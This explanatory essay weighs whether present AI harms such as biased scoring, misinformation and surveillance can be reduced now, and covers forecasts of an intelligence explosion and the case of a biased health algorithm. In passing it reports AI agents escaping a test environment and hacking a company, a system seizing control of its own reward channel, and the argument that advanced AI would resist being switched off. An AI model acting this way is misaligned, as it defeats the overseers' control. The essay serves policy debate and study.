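# Can present AI harms be reduced without waiting for scientific breakthroughs?

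## What is the claim about present AI harms, and who disputes it?

The present-harms argument in AI policy is the view that harm from AI systems already in use should get attention before the risk that a future system wipes out humanity or takes control away from it. People have argued over it for about ten years. One version adds that present harms are also easier to reduce, because the work does not depend on a discovery whose timing nobody can plan. That version dates from 30 May 2023 and was a response to a declaration published the same day.

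The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a preamble, the center explained that people found it hard to voice worries about the most severe risks and that it wanted to open up discussion. It did not ask anyone to drop other concerns. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the center, said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that the world was already grappling with misinformation and malicious use, and that governments and companies had to confront extinction as well. Critics objected to the priority the signatories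 gave to the risk of extinction.

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the AI research group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan, who studies AI's effects on society, replied that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that extinction from AI is not urgent. They supposed that most signatories expected runaway AI to require a significant scientific advance that nobody can foresee. They argued that existing systems already do concentrated harm, will deepen inequality, and can help governments and companies erode freedom. On these problems, they wrote, "we don’t have to wait for some unpredictable scientific advance to make progress".

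That claim is fairly modest. They promised progress but no cure. They also wanted extreme future risks to be part of the discussion without dominating it, and they asked for institutions that could reduce existing risks and address new ones as people learn more about them. Their premises, especially the one about timing, need separate scrutiny, but several of the claim's terms need to be defined first.

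### The terms of the dispute

A present harm is damage that AI systems already in use are doing to people or institutions. In the dispute between the Center for AI Safety and its critics, an existential risk is the risk that AI leads to human extinction or to a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some writers use the term more broadly, so two people can agree that AI poses an existential risk and mean different things. In a glossary of the debate in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas note that researchers who work on present harms also apply "existential" to threats against the existence of a particular person or community. The standfirst of Garrison Lovely's essay in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) counts extreme disruption of the labour market as an existential risk.

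Lazar and his co-authors claimed only that present AI harms can be mitigated, meaning made less frequent or less severe. Assurance is a stricter standard that requires justified confidence that a system will not cause a given harm at all. A bank that halves the number of reliable borrowers its software wrongly turns away has mitigated a harm, but it still cannot assure the next applicant of a correct decision.

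A scientific breakthrough is a discovery whose date and content nobody can plan, unlike the application or steady improvement of known methods. Comparing a hiring tool's error rates for men and women, for example, applies known methods. According to Lazar and colleagues, the signatories had in mind an unforeseeable advance that would make runaway AI possible. But a remedy can also depend on an unforeseeable advance, for instance if nobody yet knows how to ensure that a language model never invents a fact. The claim that progress can start now is about remedies, so forecasts of when superintelligence (an AI that outperforms people at almost every cognitive task) will arrive cannot settle it.

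### Two kinds of AI system

"AI" covers at least two sorts of system here, and the prospects for a remedy differ between them.

To build a predictive model, developers start with past cases whose outcomes they know, such as old loans and records of who repaid. The model learns patterns that link applicants' details to the outcome and uses them to score each new applicant. A person or a fixed rule turns the score into a decision. Because the system answers one question that its operator knows in advance, an auditor can compare its scores with what later happened, check whether it errs more often for one group than for another, and advise the bank to change it or switch it off. The auditor's task is well defined, despite complications such as the bank never learning whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

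A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many tasks that its developer never specified. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, images or other data, a stage called pre-training, and then they or their customers adapt it to particular uses. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, another reply to the Statement, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe pre-training as replacing the narrow, task-by-task training of earlier systems. This generality makes harm harder to prevent, because a developer cannot list every use in advance and so cannot test every use. Bristow and colleagues point out that a system that behaves as people want in one setting may not do so in another. Someone could therefore consistently believe that known methods are enough for credit scoring but not for chatbots.

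### Three standard harms

The debate returns again and again to biased decisions, misinformation and surveillance.

An automated hiring tool, for example, makes biased decisions when it systematically marks down applicants from one group, so that people lose interviews for reasons unrelated to the job. Bristow and colleagues object to calling such a result a mere "misalignment" when it affects someone's hiring prospects, credit score or criminal record.

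One present harm is false information. In the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapons components, and US forces had planes in the air for a boarding operation before officials noticed the error. CNN first reported the incident, and Branko Marcetic retells it in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026). Nobody involved meant to deceive anyone, but other cases involve deliberate fakes, such as generated images of events that never took place.

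The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in 2024 that the Israeli army used an automated surveillance system called "Where's Daddy?" to track people it had targeted in Gaza so that it could bomb them once they entered their families' homes. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites this use as an example of harm from AI that does exactly what its operators want.

The right remedy depends on whether the harm comes from a system's errors or from its purpose. A more accurate chatbot might have spared the navy its false alarm, but greater accuracy would help a tracking system find more people at home. When the purpose is the problem, better engineering does little to help, and the remedy has to come from law or from whoever gives the orders.

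### Who holds which position

People who put present harms first disagree about future risks. Richards and colleagues think extinction through a rogue superintelligence is possible but very unlikely, and they want some research on it to continue. They expect plenty of warning, because AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres, and whole supply chains would have to run without human labour before AI could do without us. *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, by the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, takes a harder line, as its title suggests. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the tech critic Paris Marx suspects a commercial motive behind warnings of catastrophe and doubts that the industry is a trustworthy guide to where its technology is heading. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is closer to the middle. It works on current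 and near-future problems, but its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously while refusing to make human-level AI the only focus.

*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) sets out the argument for putting later risks first. The argument is that it is possible to build a machine far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world, and to do so fairly soon. Unless its makers align it, meaning they get it to pursue what they intend, it may pursue something else at our expense. Almost any goal would also give such a machine reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Anyone who accepts this argument will find it hard to rank extinction below biased hiring. Hinton, whom Häggström quotes, considers the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination,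 though he adds that these are happening now and need urgent attention.

Häggström expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but he found that such demands came overwhelmingly from people who work on present harms. This finding deserves some caution because he says he sympathizes with the other camp, and he bases it on a reading of the literature rather than a count. Politicians have since been blunter about priorities than researchers were. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to make reining in the leading AI laboratories and banning superintelligence its top priority.

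Some people reject the ranking altogether because they think the two problems depend on each other. Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same changes in research culture, technical work and government policy would reduce both. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, likewise saw more synergy than competition. If Baum and Krakovna are right, the choice posed by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan is partly false. But Lazar, Howard and Narayanan also want institutions that address both problems, so they are closer to this view than their title suggests.

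Bristow and colleagues reject the caricature of a debate between an "Ethics" camp, which cares about present social harms and thinks their causes are social, and an "Alignment" camp, which cares about future extinction and thinks the problem is technical. They find that people in both supposed camps support many of the same policies, distrust technology companies' commitment to responsibility, and worry that design flaws will be harder to reverse later. Many others fit neither description, including security professionals, open-source developers and people who want AI to advance faster. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are also misleading, because bias will persist for the foreseeable future and a system that escapes control could do serious damage within a decade. Häggström would drop these terms for a similar reason.

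They do find real differences between the camps. The main one is how likely people consider AI agents that nobody can control. Many in the Alignment camp think such agents will eventually be possible, while the Ethics camp considers the prospect negligible for the foreseeable future. Their values also differ. One tradition tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. The caricature seems wrong about the people in both camps, but they still disagree about which problems to address first, and legislators have to make that choice.

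### The dispute from 2016 to 2026

The dispute over whether superintelligence distracts from present AI harms is older than chatbots. The mathematician Irving Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1966, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry to a wide audience. When Baum wrote in 2016, he was responding in part to Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who had called superintelligence a distraction from AI's real problems, which at the time included race and gender bias, violence by military robots and injuries from self-driving cars. Two years later, Krakovna was still hearing the complaint from colleagues in machine learning. Although she was concerned with advanced AI herself, she conceded that she would have been very happy if the press had stopped covering superintelligence and written about current systems instead.

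In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gathered over 30,000 signatures, but drew criticism from researchers who thought it neglected harms the industry was already causing. The Statement followed on 30 May. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan responded to it the same day, and more criticism appeared in June. Public interest then faded, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which describes people moving on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. But in December 2025 James O'Sullivan was still arguing, in Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, that talk of hypothetical catastrophe draws attention away from real people,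 such as the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates.

Events in the summer of 2026 revived the dispute. OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Outside investigators later estimated that about 1,200 agents were involved. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 per cent. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* argues that the incidents call for fear and aggressive regulation. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that interviewers accepted such estimates while barely asking where they came from.

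Richard Seymour argued in the socialist magazine Jacobin that warnings of extinction are a bid for investment that distracts from real damage (*AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, 2026). Leigh Phillips replied there the next day that earlier false alarms are not evidence against a real danger, and that sceptics should revise their views when the facts change (*AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, 2026).

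Marcetic's article followed in Jacobin on 24 September, with a different emphasis from the 2023 reply. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan could assume that even most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off, but nobody can take that agreement for granted after Coxon and Hubinger. Marcetic thinks present systems are nowhere near superintelligence. He accepts that rogue agents deserve investigation and worry, but bases his case on the damage from error-prone software that institutions are forcing into war, health care and education. He also connects the two dangers, since a war between the United States and China over an imaginary cargo could have become nuclear.

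## Does the argument for putting present harms first hold?

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan made their case in a short blog post, and most of the argument sits in a couple of paragraphs. Set out as premises, it runs as follows:

1. Runaway AI requires a significant scientific advance that nobody can anticipate.
2. AI systems already in use are doing serious harm.
3. People can reduce those harms now, without waiting for an unpredictable advance.
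4. So present harms should have priority over the risk of extinction.

Lazar and colleagues think most signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk* believe the premise about runaway AI, but they do not quite assert it themselves, and they continue with "If this is so". They cite no survey, so the premise is a guess about what other people think, and the conclusion is conditional on it. To signatories who disagree, they reply that anyone who believes existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down the data centres and hand everything over to governments. They argue that safety researchers who believe this should stop trying to make the systems safe and call for their elimination.

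That leaves out many people, including those who put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent but think closing one laboratory would only pass the lead to a less careful one. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that until safety research makes progress, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who will take the risk. People in that position can keep working on safety without being inconsistent.

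### What "waiting for an advance" means

A danger can arise from a scientific advance, or its remedy can depend on one. Critics of long-term safety work also claim that nobody can study the danger before the advance arrives. These three claims support different conclusions.

If the danger does not exist until somebody makes the advance, extinction is less urgent today, and it makes sense to watch for signs of change. Richards and colleagues propose "checkpoints" for this. One is the automation of whole supply chains, which they expect to be slow because robotics lags far behind software. Another is governments giving an AI control of weapons of mass destruction, which they would have to do before it could kill people directly. People could step in at each point. But this supports postponing safety research only if the warning comes early enough for the research to finish. Bengio and colleagues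 describe a path with fewer visible checkpoints, in which companies and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI because human checking is slow and expensive and their rivals have dropped it.

If nobody can study the danger in advance, early research is a waste of money, which is a much stronger conclusion. Richards and colleagues come close to it when they write that unknowns grow exponentially the further ahead one forecasts, making it impractical to plan around such forecasts. El Louadi (2025) complains in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a sceptical review of extinction warnings, that money is going to governance mechanisms that nobody can design until the threatening system exists.

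This seems too strong. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2024 researchers had already produced some of the relevant failures in laboratory experiments, such as a system taking control of the channel that supplies its reward. The escaped OpenAI agents of 2026 are a later case from outside the laboratory. Governance can also begin before superintelligence exists. Bengio and colleagues propose rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches a stated capability, such as breaking into computer systems, and relax if progress slows. To write such a rule, a legislator needs a description of the capability and a test for it. Richards and colleagues themselves expect some research on existential risk to be useful soon, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour that no engineer intended. Their objection is stronger against detailed plans for a system many generations away, since much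 of that work could turn out not to apply.

The remaining possibility is that the remedy needs a discovery. Bengio and colleagues accept something like this. They list problems that need "breakthroughs" before anyone can build reliably safe AI:

- overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing output;
- making systems behave predictably in new situations;
- understanding what happens inside large models;
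- reducing bias and taking account of the values of the many populations that AI will affect;
- handling failures that have so far appeared only in theory or in the laboratory.

They do not know whether technical work can solve these problems in time, but they conclude that it has to start early. They ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

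So the need for a breakthrough can support either side. Lazar and colleagues think effort is better directed at problems that don't have to wait for one, while Bengio and colleagues think problems that do need one require a head start. They can both be right, because the first point is about how much an effort achieves and the second is about when it has to begin. Bias is also on the list of problems that need breakthroughs, although it is a standard example of a present harm. Present harms, like future ones, therefore include some that already have remedies and some whose remedies have yet to be discovered.

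### Is runaway AI still a distant prospect?

At least some prominent people in the field no longer think the argument holds. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Anthropic's Dario Amodei in 2016, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and turn out safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports.

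Much of the change in forecasts comes from AI systems doing a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Its co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. AI systems that are good at research act as extra researchers and produce better systems, which enlarge the research workforce further. The paper reports that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

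The premise that runaway AI needs an unforeseeable advance is much less reassuring if machines can make discoveries in quantity, because the need for a discovery would then no longer be a reason to expect a long wait. An intelligence explosion would still depend on discoveries that nobody can predict today, perhaps including whole new approaches to AI.

Whether the loop would speed up depends partly on the returns to research effort, or *r*. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, but it also adds to the automated workforce. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added workforce and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate. If it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels after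 full automation, and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

An intelligence explosion might not happen. The data behind these estimates are thin, and the models are stylized. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, but nobody yet knows whether they do. The length of training runs, which can be three months or more, may also matter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth towards a vertical asymptote, where capability would become infinite at a finite date, requires the time for each cycle of AI improving AI to shrink rapidly towards zero. Developers may avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving an existing model, though it is unclear how far that can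 go. Ord also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching an asymptote, so his result does not rule out very fast progress.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct measurement so far of how much AI is speeding up AI development. METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though human researchers still direct the work.

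These figures are less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the conclusions.

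Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecast dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their simpler extrapolations for this milestone fall between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. The METR assessment was their largest source of evidence, so their forecasts share its weaknesses.

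Their own forecasting record is a reason for caution about any date. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for when a company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier. The jump in November followed. Under even the group's most aggressive model, an acceleration as large as the one they now infer from METR's report had less than a 4 per cent chance.

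Some people who took the report seriously did not go as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent, and worries that some people are treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline.

Earlier in the year, Hinton seemed to expect slower progress. In remarks Fortune (2026) published in June, he expected AI to match Albert Einstein at some point in the next 20 years, but "maybe not in the next few". By September he had put his name to the paper by Chan and colleagues, which treats the full automation of AI research within a few years as a serious possibility.

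El Louadi made the firmest case against all of this in November 2025, but a year later part of it is out of date. He put any misaligned superintelligence at least five to ten years away, and argued that nobody had ever observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement in an AI system and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR has since found signs of acceleration at one company, but they reflect people working faster with AI, so his narrower point about autonomous self-improvement still stands.

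The premise that runaway AI is distant may still be true, but it is no longer safe to assume. Lifland and colleagues, who are forecasters, call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. This is roughly what Lazar and colleagues said in 2023 that anyone worried about runaway AI should do.

### The premises about present harms

The other two premises don't depend on the one about runaway AI. A faulty hiring tool harms the applicants it rejects whether or not superintelligence is near. Hardly anyone disputes that AI already does harm, and Bengio and colleagues call misinformation and algorithmic discrimination "already evident today".

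It is less certain that people can reduce these harms now, and the answer may differ from harm to harm. El Louadi wants governments to put observable harms first, but in his table he rates only the displacement of workers as highly tractable. He rates bias as medium and the concentration of power as low. These are one person's judgements, and they are not entirely consistent, since he calls bias highly tractable elsewhere in the same article. Still, the low rating for power is a problem for the argument, because Lazar and colleagues think the greatest risks come from people who use technology to accumulate power and wealth, and El Louadi considers that harm the hardest to reduce.

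A promise only to make progress is also easy to keep. A city that spends a large sum on audits and prevents a handful of wrong decisions has made progress without waiting for a discovery. But ranking priorities requires knowing whether the audits were the best use of the money.

### From acting now to acting first

The urgency of a harm depends on what a delay in addressing it would do, but Lazar and colleagues treat nearness as the main sign of urgency. Until faulty credit software is fixed, it wrongly turns away more borrowers each month. Putting off preparation for a later danger does no harm at first, but may do a great deal if the preparation takes years. Chan and colleagues note that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into one recipient at a time. They add that legal and institutional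 safeguards can take years to set up. Work on such safeguards may therefore have to begin long before the danger arrives, even if it requires no scientific discovery.

The case for putting present harms first is strongest on tractability. An auditor can change a system that a bank already uses and then measure whether errors fall. Someone working on how to control superhuman AI has no such system to test and may be solving the wrong problem. A low chance of success should count against a project, and Bengio and colleagues do not claim that this work is likely to succeed.

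The size of the harm is a reason to put extinction first. Lazar and colleagues write that other AI risks "are as important" as extinction, but they do not argue for this at any length, and it is hard to see how biased decisions or misinformation could be as bad as the death of everyone. Richards and colleagues have a better reply. They compare the case for putting extinction first to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. They say that nobody lives by that rule and that it would justify bombing data centres. This is a good objection to arguments that rely on infinite losses or tiny probabilities, but a weak one to someone who thinks that the chance of extinction is 10 per cent and that eight billion deaths would be a very large finite loss.

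Not all large harms depend on runaway AI. Lazar and colleagues expect that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI could, and much sooner. Richards and colleagues make a similar point about flawed software in a nuclear strike system. A government that puts nearer dangers first could therefore still devote much of its effort to preventing catastrophes.

The best problem for the next researcher to work on depends on how much one more person would add, given how many already work on it. Knowing which problem is bigger or easier does not settle this. The first person to study a neglected problem may achieve more than the thousandth to join a more important one. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that more work on many safety problems may make progress because those problems have had comparatively little. They cite estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern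 safety. These estimates suggest neglect, but they do not measure how much an extra paper would help.

Richards and colleagues compare the risk of extinction from AI to the risk from asteroids. A large strike is possible and could wipe us out, yet societies spend relatively little on preventing one because other problems are more pressing. This is a reasonable argument against making extinction a top priority. But societies still spend something on asteroids, so the comparison is consistent with funding a modest programme of early research.

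### A worked example of timing

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a remedy for some future danger takes 10 years of research. There is a 20 per cent chance that the danger arrives in year 5, a 30 per cent chance that it arrives in year 15, and a 50 per cent chance that it never arrives. Exposure is the number of years in which the danger exists and the remedy does not.

If research starts now, the remedy is ready in year 10. A danger that arrives in year 5 (probability 0.2) leaves five years of exposure, and one that arrives in year 15 (probability 0.3) leaves none, so the expected exposure is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 1 year. If research starts only when the danger arrives, exposure lasts 10 years in either case, so the expected exposure is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 5 years. Starting now reduces expected exposure by four years, even though there is an even chance that nobody will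 ever need the remedy.

The table adds two variations that bear on the objections above.

| When the research happens | Exposure if danger arrives in year 5 | Exposure if danger arrives in year 15 | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it starts now | 5 years | 0 years | 1 year |
| Half starts now; half has to wait for the danger | 5 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| All of it starts at a warning three years ahead | 7 years | 7 years | 3.5 years |
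| All of it starts when the danger arrives | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |

In the second row, the claim that nobody can study the danger in advance is treated as half right, and starting early still halves the exposure. In the third row, a checkpoint gives three years' notice. That is better than no notice, but waiting adds no exposure only if the notice is at least as long as the research takes.

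Nobody can plan the date of a breakthrough, so a fixed period of 10 years is unrealistic. Suppose instead that the research takes either 2 years or 18, with equal probability, which keeps the average at 10. Starting now then leaves 1.75 expected years of exposure, and starting on arrival still leaves 5. Research that never succeeds doesn't reduce exposure. But learning early that no technical remedy is in sight would still be useful, because Bengio and colleagues think governments would then need extreme measures.

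Present harms can still receive more resources than the future danger. If a country has a hundred AI researchers and the long project needs ten, the other ninety can work on bias, fraud and surveillance. Present harms then have priority in the ordinary sense, and the country still saves its four expected years. Lazar and colleagues, who did not want extreme risks ignored, could accept this arrangement. Their argument may well justify assigning ninety researchers to present harms, but it gives no reason to delay the long project unless its ten researchers would otherwise prevent enough present harm to outweigh the years saved.

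The example is also awkward for people with very short timelines. If the danger is certain to arrive in year 1, starting the 10-year project now leaves nine years of exposure, only one fewer than waiting for the danger to arrive. Starting now and also postponing the danger by nine years would leave none. Someone who believes the forecast for 2027 therefore has more reason to support a pause than a long research programme, and a pause depends mainly on law, inspection and agreement between rivals.

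## Can biased decisions be reduced with existing methods?

The claim that present harms can be reduced without a scientific breakthrough should be easiest to defend for predictive models, because auditors can often check their scores against what later happened. Researchers and campaigners have worked for more than a decade to make such models fair, and have found a flaw in American health software that was simple to correct, at least in theory. But Amsterdam followed most of the available advice and still had to abandon its system.

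### A health algorithm with the wrong target

American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to pick out the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used. They had the software's inputs, its scores and data on what later happened to the patients, which outside researchers rarely get. Their main sample, from a large academic hospital, included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically put forward anyone scoring above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

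At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients were therefore sicker on average than White patients with the same score, even though the software did not use race as an input.

The cause was the software's target, the quantity its developers had trained it to predict. Health records have no entry for "future need for care", so the developers used the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care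 even among insured patients, lower trust in doctors, and doctors' own prejudices. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how much care Black patients needed, and an audit that only compared predicted with actual spending would not have detected the problem.

The paper's often-quoted estimate comes from a simulation in which removing the bias raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the cut-off were equally sick in both groups. The result measures the size of the bias, but it relies on knowing how sick everyone turned out to be, which no hospital knows in advance.

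They also trained three replacement models with the same method and data, changing only the target. The gains were smaller but still large, as the results for the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores show:

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
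| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black and found more of the illness. It was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme's main purpose is to save money.

The reported 84 per cent reduction in bias comes from a separate exercise. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost, which cut the excess to 7,758 with no other changes to the software. The new scores misjudged past patients less, but nobody measured whether more Black patients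 got a nurse or became healthier as a result.

Human review did little to correct the original scores. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2 per cent of the patients who enrolled in the hospital's programme were Black. If doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2 per cent.

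### What happened after the correction

The paper did not name the manufacturer, but Senator Ron Wyden (2024) identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. Soon after publication, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth either to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or to stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Optum had reproduced the researchers' results, but a press report in the AI Incident Database quotes it as calling their conclusion "misleading".

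Five years later, Obermeyer told the Senate Finance Committee in written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use. He did not name them, so it is unclear whether Optum ever put the new target into its product. There is good evidence that the correction works on past records, but much less evidence that anyone adopted it.

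The same flaw seems to be common elsewhere. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues worked with dozens of organisations, and a wrong target was the most frequent cause of bias they found (*Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, 2021). Clinics, for example, try to predict which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but their records also include patients who had no way of getting there. Lenders have data on income but not on "creditworthiness", and police have arrest data, which leave out crimes that nobody reported. The *Playbook* advises organisations to write down what the model should ideally predict, compare that with what it does predict, and retrain it on something closer to the ideal. If they can't, it advises them to collect better data or stop using the model.

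One of the *Playbook*'s partners wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes. A model trained on every patient would have treated those who had never had a blood test as healthy. The partner instead trained its model only on patients with test results, used it to score the untested patients, and planned to send home testing kits to those with the highest scores. The Veterans Health Administration's *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* reports racial bias in two more predictive models that did not use race. The agency's teams were revising both models.

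Correcting a score may still leave care unequal. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* re-examines the hospital case and notes that enrolment also depends on whether staff can reach patients, speak their language and gain their trust. A hospital therefore has to check who enrols after it changes the software.

### Three ways to measure unfairness

Once Obermeyer and colleagues had compared the scores with patients' actual illnesses, the change needed was fairly obvious. In many other cases, people disagree about what a fair model would do even when they have the same figures.

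Take a welfare office that uses software to flag applications for investigation. Some applications deserve it and others are in order. Three measures are common:

- The false positive rate is the share of people with applications in order whom the software flags anyway.
- The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people whose applications are in order.
- Statistical parity means that the software flags the same share of every group.

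An honest applicant cares about the false positive rate, because it is their chance of being wrongly flagged for investigation. An investigator cares about the false discovery rate, because if it differs between groups, a flag is weaker evidence of wrongdoing for one group than for another. Statistical parity appeals to people who think an office should not treat one group as more suspect than another, or who distrust the records that make one group look more suspect.

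These measures became a matter of public argument in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for White ones. But COMPAS satisfied other standards of fairness, such as calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same level of risk in each group. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes the long academic dispute that followed over whether unequal error rates matter.

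### Why the measures conflict

The conflict follows from arithmetic. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group's applications that deserve investigation. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those applications that the software flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate.

In a group of *N* people, the software correctly flags *N* × *p* × TPR. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If PPV is 0.8, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people whose applications are in order gives the false positive rate (FPR):

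FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

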